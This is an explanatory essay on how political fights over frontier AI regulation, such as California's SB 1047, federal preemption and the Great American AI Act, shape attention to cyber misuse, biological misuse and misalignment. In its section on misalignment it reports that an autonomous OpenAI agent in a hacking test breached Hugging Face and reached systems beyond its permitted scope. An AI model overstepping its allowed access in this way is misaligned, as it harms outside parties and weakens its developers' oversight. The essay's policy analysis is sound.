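# How political conflict over frontier AI regulation shapes which safety risks receive attention

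## The regulatory fights, the risks, and how attention is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have fought over the rules these companies should follow. In the United States, much of the fight has been over which level of government should write the rules. These fights affect which dangers people hear about as well as the law, and observers disagree about whether they draw attention to those dangers or away from them. A controversial bill can make an obscure danger widely known, but it can also fill a year of hearings with arguments about jurisdiction while the danger gets no closer look.

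### The fights from 2024 to the end of 2026

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against extreme risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State lawmakers mostly addressed other AI issues that year. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws in 41 states. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual imagery made without consent, and seventeen dealt with AI in political advertising. Only Colorado put broad duties on developers, and its law targeted discrimination in decisions about matters such as housing and jobs.

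Technology companies began to lobby for preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Much of the later dispute is about how strong preemption should be. A federal "ceiling" bars states from going beyond the federal rule, while a federal "floor" overrides only weaker state laws. Congress has preempted state law many times. In 1967 it overrode state rules on car emissions and let only California seek a waiver. But as Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, Congress has typically replaced the state rules it removed with a federal rule.

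The first attempt at preemption for AI offered no such replacement. A Republican budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, during a 27-hour run of votes, according to Inside Privacy. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, sponsored the amendment. A majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell argued that states can fight robocalls and deepfakes and make rules for self-driving cars, concerns far removed from the extreme risks of SB 1047.

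That September California enacted SB 53, a narrower law for frontier developers, and supporters of preemption tried again. A draft executive order leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently put it on hold while Congress made another attempt at preemption, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). In early December House Republicans failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. Semafor described a split party in which President Donald Trump sided with industry, other Republicans warned of federal overreach, and Senator Cynthia Lummis wanted a minimum national standard that states could exceed.

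Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress can, so this one relies on pressure. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" lose access to some federal broadband money, and a task force at the Justice Department has the job of contesting state rules on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its aims, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), are child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI.

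Frontier risks regained attention in June 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order for voluntary government testing of new frontier models. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It combined safety duties for large developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies develop models, and safety groups immediately attacked the preemption, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

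On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations in total. They also narrowed the preemption of state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it now covers only the catastrophic-risk matters that the bill itself regulates and leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states.

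On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. By 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump remains president, so a bill still needs either his signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

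Two proposals came out on 19 November. Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released the outline of a SAFE AI Act, with compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

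At the end of November, neither outline had a published bill text, and Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes. The Associated Press reported in early December that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. Even so, federal proposals have changed considerably. In July 2025, the proposal under consideration was a ten-year ban on state rules with nothing to replace them. Less than a year and a half later, the leading House proposals consisted of federal duties that states may exceed.

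The European Union's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of models that carry "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks and report incidents. The accompanying code of practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

### Three risks, and the harms already here

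*Cyber misuse* is using AI to break into, damage or spy on computer systems. Suppose a criminal who cannot program asks a model to find an unpatched flaw in the software that runs a town's water supply, and the model finds one and writes the code to exploit it. The whole attack can take place on computers, and so can much of the defence, since the utility can use the same search to find and fix the flaw first.

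*Biological misuse* is people using AI to make or spread dangerous pathogens or toxins. An example is someone with no laboratory training who gets a model to coach them through growing a dangerous virus, including how to fix failed attempts. They still need materials, equipment and some manual skill. These requirements give defenders other places to intervene, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA, and also make it hard to tell how much the model's advice adds.

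*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI test that prompts models to pursue advanced hacking. OpenAI had asked for hacking within the test, but Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the system had reached "systems it was never supposed to touch" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

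In both kinds of misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the model as a tool, whereas misalignment can cause harm that nobody intends. The Hugging Face breach shows that incidents can be hard to classify, because to the victim it was a cyberattack like any other. A researcher counting news stories or hearings could file it under cyber misuse or misalignment, and the totals for 2026 will depend on that choice.

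*Present harms* are harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and harm to children. If a landlord's screening software turns down qualified tenants because of their race, they can complain and sue the landlord in a court that has seen similar cases. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, data privacy and consumer protection as the subjects of the recent surge in state laws. Most of these harms arise where somebody uses a system, and states have long regulated users such as landlords, employers and shops. The three frontier risks depend much more on what a developer builds and how the developer tests and guards it. Partly for that reason, Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for federal rules strongest in model development.

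Frontier laws also set a threshold for the scale of harm. The Great American AI Act draft defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Widespread fake sexual images of schoolchildren would probably fall outside that definition, however many children they hurt. Cyber misuse can fall into either category, since a small theft from one firm is a present harm and a long power grid failure could be a catastrophe. The distinction between present harms and catastrophic risks is useful, but it depends on scale and on how much has happened so far, and both can change.

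### Three kinds of attention

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process that determines which issues get discussed, before anyone decides what to do about them. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power lies partly in keeping an issue from being raised at all. In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a study of the news media's role in agenda-setting. They had interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and the issues those voters thought important closely matched the issues the news had covered most. The match did not prove that coverage caused concern, and most of the evidence about AI has the same limitation.

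In Congress, the agenda depends partly on committee boundaries. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into eleven bills (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee cleared the bills that came to it in July. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee, and 107 Democrats had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Lau and colleagues note that after the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The outcome of these disputes helps determine when Congress considers risks such as pathogens, even though nobody was arguing about those risks.

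"Attention" covers several things that need not move together.

*Public attention* is what people and news media notice and worry about, and researchers measure it with polls and news counts. By that measure, AI now gets a lot of attention. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and voters in the same election passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of engineered viruses could have given the same answer. Neither poll figure measures how much attention any of the three risks gets.

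*Legislative attention* is what bills, hearings and laws address, measured by their texts and records. Raw bill counts overstate it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. A bill's text can also fail to cover the event its sponsors have in mind. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties, but the breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

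*Working attention* is the staff, money, testing and defences devoted to a risk. For cyber misuse, one measure is the resources of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect water systems, hospitals and power grids. Representative Josh Gottheimer pressed in November 2026 for CISA to have enough people and money, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Working attention can grow without a new law. Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Legislation can also be proposed without increasing working attention. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, but a draft authorisation provides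 no funding.

### Neglect, and what would count as evidence

*Neglect* here means attention that is low against a stated benchmark, because calling a risk neglected is meaningless without a standard for how much attention it should get. Very few of the 107 state laws of 2024 dealt with pathogens, cyberattacks or misaligned systems. The states got their priorities about right if the benchmark is the number of people AI had already hurt, but they might have got them wrong if it is experts' ratings of how severe each risk could be. A third benchmark, what current models can do when researchers test them, changes every few months, so a level of attention that was ample in 2024 may be far too low in 2026.

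Having twenty-two laws on deepfakes and one on catastrophic risk is also weak evidence that catastrophic risk is neglected. A single statute on catastrophic risk can cover the few companies that train frontier models, while rules on deepfakes may have to reach every campaign, school and website in a state. Comparing money and staff would be fairer, but companies do not publish most of what they spend on each risk.

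If attention to a risk rose or fell during a political fight, three kinds of evidence can help show whether the fight caused the change.

The easiest evidence to check is timing. If attention shifts just after a veto or a vote, the fight may have caused it, but other things happen in the same weeks. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published on 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure, so the breach can explain some of the urgency in its sponsors' statements but not why the bill exists. The breach could more plausibly have prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, although two days is a short time to write a bill.

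Comparing jurisdictions works somewhat better. California had a loud fight over frontier safety in 2024, while most states had none. The EU wrote its rules without an American-style contest over preemption. If conflict drives attention, places with more conflict should show different patterns of news, bills and spending. But California is also home to many of the companies, so it would probably have paid more attention anyway. News of its fights also reached every other state, which blurs the contrast between them.

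Experiments deal with both problems. A researcher randomly assigns people to read about a political fight over AI, about the risk alone, or about something unrelated, and then asks what worries them. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups comes from the reading. But one article in a survey is a poor substitute for two years of headlines, and the answers measure only public attention, not whether a committee held a hearing or a company hired another biologist.

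People draw four competing conclusions from this evidence about how the fights affect attention to risks. One is that the quarrel over who may regulate takes time and interest away from the risks themselves. Another is nearly the reverse, that open conflict such as the campaign over SB 1047 makes the risks better known. A third, more suspicious view is that governments and companies pick the risks that suit them, however loud or quiet the argument is. The fourth is that attention depends on events, with politicians mostly reacting to the latest breach or scare.

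## The view that the fight over rules displaces the risks themselves

People who think the fight over rules displaces the risks make two separate complaints. The first is that lawmakers argue about who may regulate AI instead of what is dangerous about it. The second is that arguments about developers' duties keep people from strengthening the things an attacker with AI would hit, such as hospital networks or the systems that detect new viruses. Both are claims about crowding out, in which more attention to one matter causes less attention to another. To support either claim, one must show that a risk got less attention than it would have without the fight, not just that it got little.

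### How an argument about who decides can crowd out the risks

Congress can deal with only a few AI bills in a year. Each needs a hearing, a committee vote and floor time in both chambers, so the time members spend on one clause leaves less for others. In September 2026 Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". Saxena reported that he was then hoping for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a floor vote on a combined package in December, six months after he first published a draft.

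Preemption can easily fill that time, because anyone in politics can have an opinion on whether Washington should overrule the states without knowing how a model works. The question also splits both parties. Chip Roy, a staunchly conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, also rejected it.

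People who disagree about almost everything else can block a bill together, because they only have to object to the same clause, not agree on what a law should contain. But they do need a public message they can all accept. A union, a child-safety group and a Republican state senator will all say that Washington should not stop states from making their own AI rules. They are much less likely to agree on how an auditor should test a model for help with bioweapons, and many of them have never had reason to think about it. So the coalition campaigns on children, jobs and civil rights and says little about pathogens or misaligned systems, even if some of its members care about those risks most.

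### What the Great American AI Act offered and took away

The dispute over the Great American AI Act fits this description well. Obernolte and Trahan combined major safety provisions with major demands on the states, and people mostly argued about what the bill demanded of the states.

Under the offer, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor licensed by the federal testing centre. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the auditors would have assessed cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control, which roughly match the three frontier risks. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that they would have checked both whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Without the check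 on quality, a company could pass by following a weak plan. Developers would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's commerce secretary renamed it in 2025. Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so another secretary could presumably rename it again or wind it down. The draft would have written the centre into law, let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, and authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with its current budget of $15 million.

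In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. Trahan's office named two Californian laws that it would override: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated content. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with federal versions that state attorneys general could help enforce. Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, along with general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights.

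The duties would have fallen on very few companies. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, said most businesses would not have to do anything. Opposition to the draft came from a much broader group. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed two technology trade groups among the supporters and the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of preemption. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but would not accept limits on states that were trying to protect workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

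State legislators from both parties objected in almost equal numbers. The signatories of a 16 June letter to Congress included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort, and the signatories came from 42 states, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reported that the signatories called the clause "extremely broad as written" and expected technology companies to use it in court against state laws that the sponsors had meant to spare.

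### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group, began running ads in Trahan's district the week the draft came out. *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a column in the Massachusetts newsletter MASSterList, describes them shot by shot. One cuts from civil rights marches of the 1960s to a claim that "AI oligarchs" want to roll those rights back and that Trahan is taking their side. The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide and a chatbot that may have advised a school gunman, and ends with a request that viewers call Trahan.

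In *The Flood* (July 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht treated these advertisements as a sign of what had gone wrong. He wrote that the campaign emphasized preemption but was "silent on the safety merits". He thought the draft's safety gains were real and that an AI safety group should at least have found the choice difficult.

Leicht attributed the campaign to two bets that he thought the safety groups had made. The first was that a later bill would be better than the one on offer, because the public was paying more attention to AI and the states kept passing laws. The second was joining a very wide alliance to defeat the 2025 moratorium. That alliance was hard to use for another purpose, because most of its members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state powers in return for narrow rules on frontier safety.

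Leicht admitted that he liked the draft, that neither bet was unreasonable, and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worried more about the next politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the alliance about privacy or copyright. That politician has now seen what can happen to a member of Congress who offers a trade.

ARI's statements mostly support his description. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign*, Chris MacKenzie presented the advertisements as a warning about risks to children and civil rights. On the day the draft came out, MacKenzie said in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online were at stake. Neither statement mentions cyberattacks, pathogens or loss of control.

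The timing partly excuses this. ARI launched its advertisements on Monday 1 June, and the sponsors did not publish the draft until Thursday, so ARI could not have used the advertisements to assess audit provisions that the public had not yet seen. But the message had hardly changed by Thursday, when the draft was public and this excuse no longer applied.

Other opponents did talk about catastrophic risk. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported, also on 1 June, that large majorities in Trahan's district opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic AI risk. An advocacy group's own poll is poor evidence of what voters think, but it shows that at least one opponent believed the subject could move them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that he welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but could not accept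 preemption. Even ARI's president, Brad Carson, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that Trahan was right to pursue federal standards. Keller added that she had just endorsed transparency rules for frontier companies that Carson had helped to develop. Leicht's criticism fits the television campaign much better than it fits the opponents' statements as a whole.

Leicht quoted no campaigner promising a better deal. Carson came fairly close when the advertisements launched, saying there were "many paths" to federal safeguards that would leave state protections in place. Carson was claiming that a better deal was possible, which is weaker than saying one was on the way.

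Lori Trahan had already rejected the idea of waiting. Her district includes Haverhill, where a Brooks Brothers factory closed in 2020 while, in her view, Congress did nothing. In May, she wrote in *Congress must act now on AI* that she could not tell people there that Congress had seen what was coming and "decided to wait for a more opportune moment".

So far the text has changed in the campaigners' favor. In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption, and in November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive. The pressure in June is an obvious explanation, although the sponsors had asked for criticism from the start. The Democrats' election victory also helped, and Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would concede less to the industry. But at the end of November the audits were still not law. If they would have caught a dangerous failure in the meantime, the delay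 was harmful, but nobody can know that yet.

The testing centre could also get more money through the annual budget. Scott Franklin, a Republican who backed the draft, said he was already seeking those funds, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Money from that source would limit the damage a dispute over preemption can do.

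### Whether preemption was itself a safety question

Safety advocates had plenty to argue about in the draft besides preemption. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could therefore justify a considerable chance of disaster, and auditors would have had to judge that trade-off.

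The definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap, because it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". It might therefore exclude a typical kind of cyber misuse, in which a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. The draft would also have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which would have removed one reason for them to be careful.

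These provisions affect how much protection the audits would have given, and none of them appears in the advertisements or in ARI's release-day statement. Their absence is the best evidence in this episode that the fight displaced the risks, but that evidence is incomplete. Specialists may have raised these points with the sponsors privately, and a television advertisement is an unlikely place to discuss auditor liability.

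But preemption also mattered for safety, because almost every binding American rule on frontier safety had come from a state, and the draft would have determined whether states could write any more. The safety case against the draft was fairly weak for existing laws. The two California laws that Trahan's office expected to disappear concern training data and watermarks, and the draft would have turned the frontier safety laws into federal duties with audits and fines of up to $1 million a day.

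The case was stronger for laws nobody had written yet. Carson complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". Under the draft, if a new model had shown a danger in 2027 that the federal rules did not cover, California could not have tightened its rules on development in response.

Trahan had answers to this. She told Hendrix that preemption without a strong federal standard is a moratorium and that she would not sign one. The three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject, and the commerce secretary could update key definitions in the meantime. She also gave state attorneys general the power to enforce the federal rules because, she told Keller, people feared weak enforcement under Trump. State enforcement helps if the federal government neglects its own rules, but not if the rules are too weak, because attorneys general cannot strengthen them.

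The objection to preemption that models change faster than Congress does was therefore an argument about safety, and time spent on it was not lost to the risks. The advertisements instead blamed the draft for endangering people whom chatbots had harmed, although its sponsors had left the states in charge of how companies deploy AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) named chatbots among the subjects that states would still control. The state legislators' reply, that courts might read the clause more broadly than its sponsors did, was fair. For example, a law that requires a chatbot to refuse certain requests might force a company to change how it trains the model. It would have been useful to argue that point in detail, which a thirty-second film cannot do.

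### The alliance that Dean Ball feared

Dean Ball, a policy writer who thought SB 1047 too sweeping, had worried about such an alliance since the day after Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that some of the bill's supporters seemed to be threatening a "revenge arc". He thought that, having lost with a bill about the largest models, they might ally with unions, campaigners against disinformation and people who simply dislike technology to push for a much broader law on how businesses use AI.

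Ball had already seen signs of this. Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to support the bill, some of whom did not believe in catastrophic risk. He thought the strategy might well work but hoped nobody would try it. He suggested splitting up the bill and considering audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately.

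The alliance did form. Encode, as the group now calls itself, joined Public Citizen, Demand Progress and local branches of the progressive network Indivisible in a petition against Trahan's plan. Encode said the petition had more than 3,800 signatures when it launched. Some of the alliance's arguments were the ones Ball had expected. In *Congress shouldn't block Massachusetts from protecting workers from AI*, Rahsaan Hall, head of the Urban League of Eastern Massachusetts, asked for openness about AI in hiring, scheduling and firing.

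By contrast, California passed a narrower frontier law after SB 1047 was defeated, and New York and Illinois passed frontier laws of their own. Trahan's office summarised the federal draft as taking away these states' rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, the same pieces Ball had proposed to separate. The broad alliance ended up defending state laws of every kind against Washington, which Ball had not discussed.

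Some broad laws did pass. Broadband Breakfast reported that Connecticut enacted one in 2026 despite a trade group's request for a veto. The veto of SB 1047 probably didn't lead to Connecticut's law, because Colorado had adopted a broad law on AI discrimination months before that veto. Such laws had supporters who had never needed an alliance with people worried about rogue AI.

### Whether developers' duties displace society's defences

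The second complaint applies even when the debate stays on safety. If Congress had spent June arguing only about audits, it would still have been arguing about what companies must do to their models, and some people think most of the protection should come from elsewhere.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for this view. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity. They think it may transform society, but that people will remain in control of it and its effects will take decades to spread. A new method becomes important only once somebody builds a product from it and organisations change how they work. Hospitals, for instance, have good reason to be slow. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

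If most harm arises when people put AI to use, and they do so gradually, there is time to prepare the places where harm would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and want it to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. Phishing is a small-scale example. A model cannot distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but the company that delivers the email can check the sender and the links. These checks also stop fraudulent emails that people write themselves or produce with a model that no American law covers.

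*AI Could Break Things*, an essay in the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, extends the reasoning to pandemics and comes closest to claiming that the fight over rules displaces attention to the risks. It recommends arguing less about models' biological abilities and doing more about viruses themselves, through better ventilation in public buildings, broad-spectrum vaccines, wastewater monitoring and spare capacity to manufacture tests. These measures would save lives even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen, so people who disagree about AI could all support them.

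The obvious objection to relying on resilience is that society cannot absorb some harms after the fact. Resilience includes much preparation, but it assumes that people can survive a first failure and learn from it. Vaccines developed in a hundred days do not help people who die before then. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody would be able to learn from the failure. The newsletter essay concedes that it is unclear whether anyone can fully address this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and that drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Better defences would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI will be like.

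Their expectation of slow change is also less reassuring about misuse than about ordinary business use. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because mistakes do serious damage and regulators are watching. A criminal gang has neither constraint, so it can try a new model on the day of release, fail many times and still profit from one success, while the hospital it is attacking may take years to replace its software. Resilience is still worth having, but there may be much less time to build it than the history of electricity suggests.

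None of this shows that the fight over developers' duties has taken anything away from defence. The Great American AI Act, for example, contained both. Its cybersecurity title would have paid for security work by people who maintain important open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial products. It would also have imposed a duty on large developers that served as a social defence, by requiring them to give those maintainers access to their models so that they could look for flaws.

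The same title would have extended a 2015 law until 2035. The law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition rules. Politics had held up its long-term renewal, partly because of hostility in Congress to CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, according to Roll Call. That dispute is separate from the one over frontier developers.

Biological defence received even less attention. The summary of the draft from Trahan's office covers dozens of sections, including one on liquid cooling for data centres, but has nothing on ventilation, vaccines or wastewater. An AI bill is an unlikely place for such measures, though, since other committees deal with public health. Governments had also neglected them after spending trillions of dollars on Covid, which is hard to blame on a dispute about AI developers.

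## The view that open conflict makes the risks better known

Others think these fights make AI risks better known. A fight over a bill gives reporters a story and gives people who have never thought about AI a reason to take a side. Both sides have to say publicly what they fear. If the bill fails, its supporters still have a draft, some willing experts and new allies for the next attempt. On this view, SB 1047 raised awareness of AI risks considerably even though it never became law.

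### Why the weaker side wants an audience

The idea is much older than AI. Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that the result of a conflict depends heavily on who joins it. If Tom is beating Dick in an argument that nobody else has noticed, and Harry joins in, the argument changes whatever Harry does. Tom therefore wants to keep the argument private, while Dick wants others to join. Schattschneider called keeping outsiders away the "privatization" of conflict and bringing them in its "socialization". A group that is losing in private can bring in legislators, newspapers and eventually voters by appealing to the government.

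In early 2024, American law put almost no binding safety duties on frontier developers, so they only had to block new ones. A few advocacy groups worried about engineered viruses could not match the companies' lobbying, but they could try to interest actors, students and unions in the issue.

Lobbyists in Washington seem to behave this way. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) draws on more than 300 interviews with people working on 98 randomly selected federal issues between 1999 and 2002. Groups that wanted change lobbied harder than groups defending existing policy, and complained of inattention about twice as often. They also usually lost, so by this standard it is normal for a first bill to fail. After two years, seven in ten defenders had got everything they wanted, compared with fewer than one in five challengers.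 After four years, 38% of the challengers had won at least something.

Hojnacki and colleagues found that the issues with the most press and congressional coverage also tended to be the most contentious. They could not tell whether the conflict or the coverage came first, so their study is less useful for judging whether conflict creates attention.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, was interested in AI safety before the fight over SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. He had proposed safety testing for advanced models in an earlier bill, SB 294, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

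The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, as well as expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed.

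The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". These included mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, so the bill covered all three frontier risks. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue them, and banned them from punishing employees for reporting dangers. It would also have set up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

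### What each side told the public

The origin of CalCompute shows how the alliance behind the bill formed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign, attributed the idea to Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with broader economic aims. The bill combined that group's wishes with those of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worried about catastrophe. The third sponsor was Encode Justice, the youth group.

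Elon Musk backed the bill, as did the actors' union and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators accepted some of its amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi.

Supporters spoke openly about biological and cyber misuse. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned of biological weapons, disruption to the financial system and a power grid shutdown. According to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), Anthropic reported that its work with biodefence and cyber experts pointed towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years, a forecast specific enough to check.

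Loss of control was much harder to find in the campaign's own statements. Astral Codex Ten described the bill as a way to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. But Wiener's office warned about what people might use AI to do, and none of the three sponsors' statements on the veto describes a system escaping its developer's control. The nearest phrase in the release is "automated crime", which a voter could easily take to mean criminals using better software. If the campaign made the risks better known, it probably did the least to publicize misalignment.

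Some opponents replied that the dangers were not real enough to legislate about. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". She wanted more attention for misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She was one of eight Californian members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with many of those problems.

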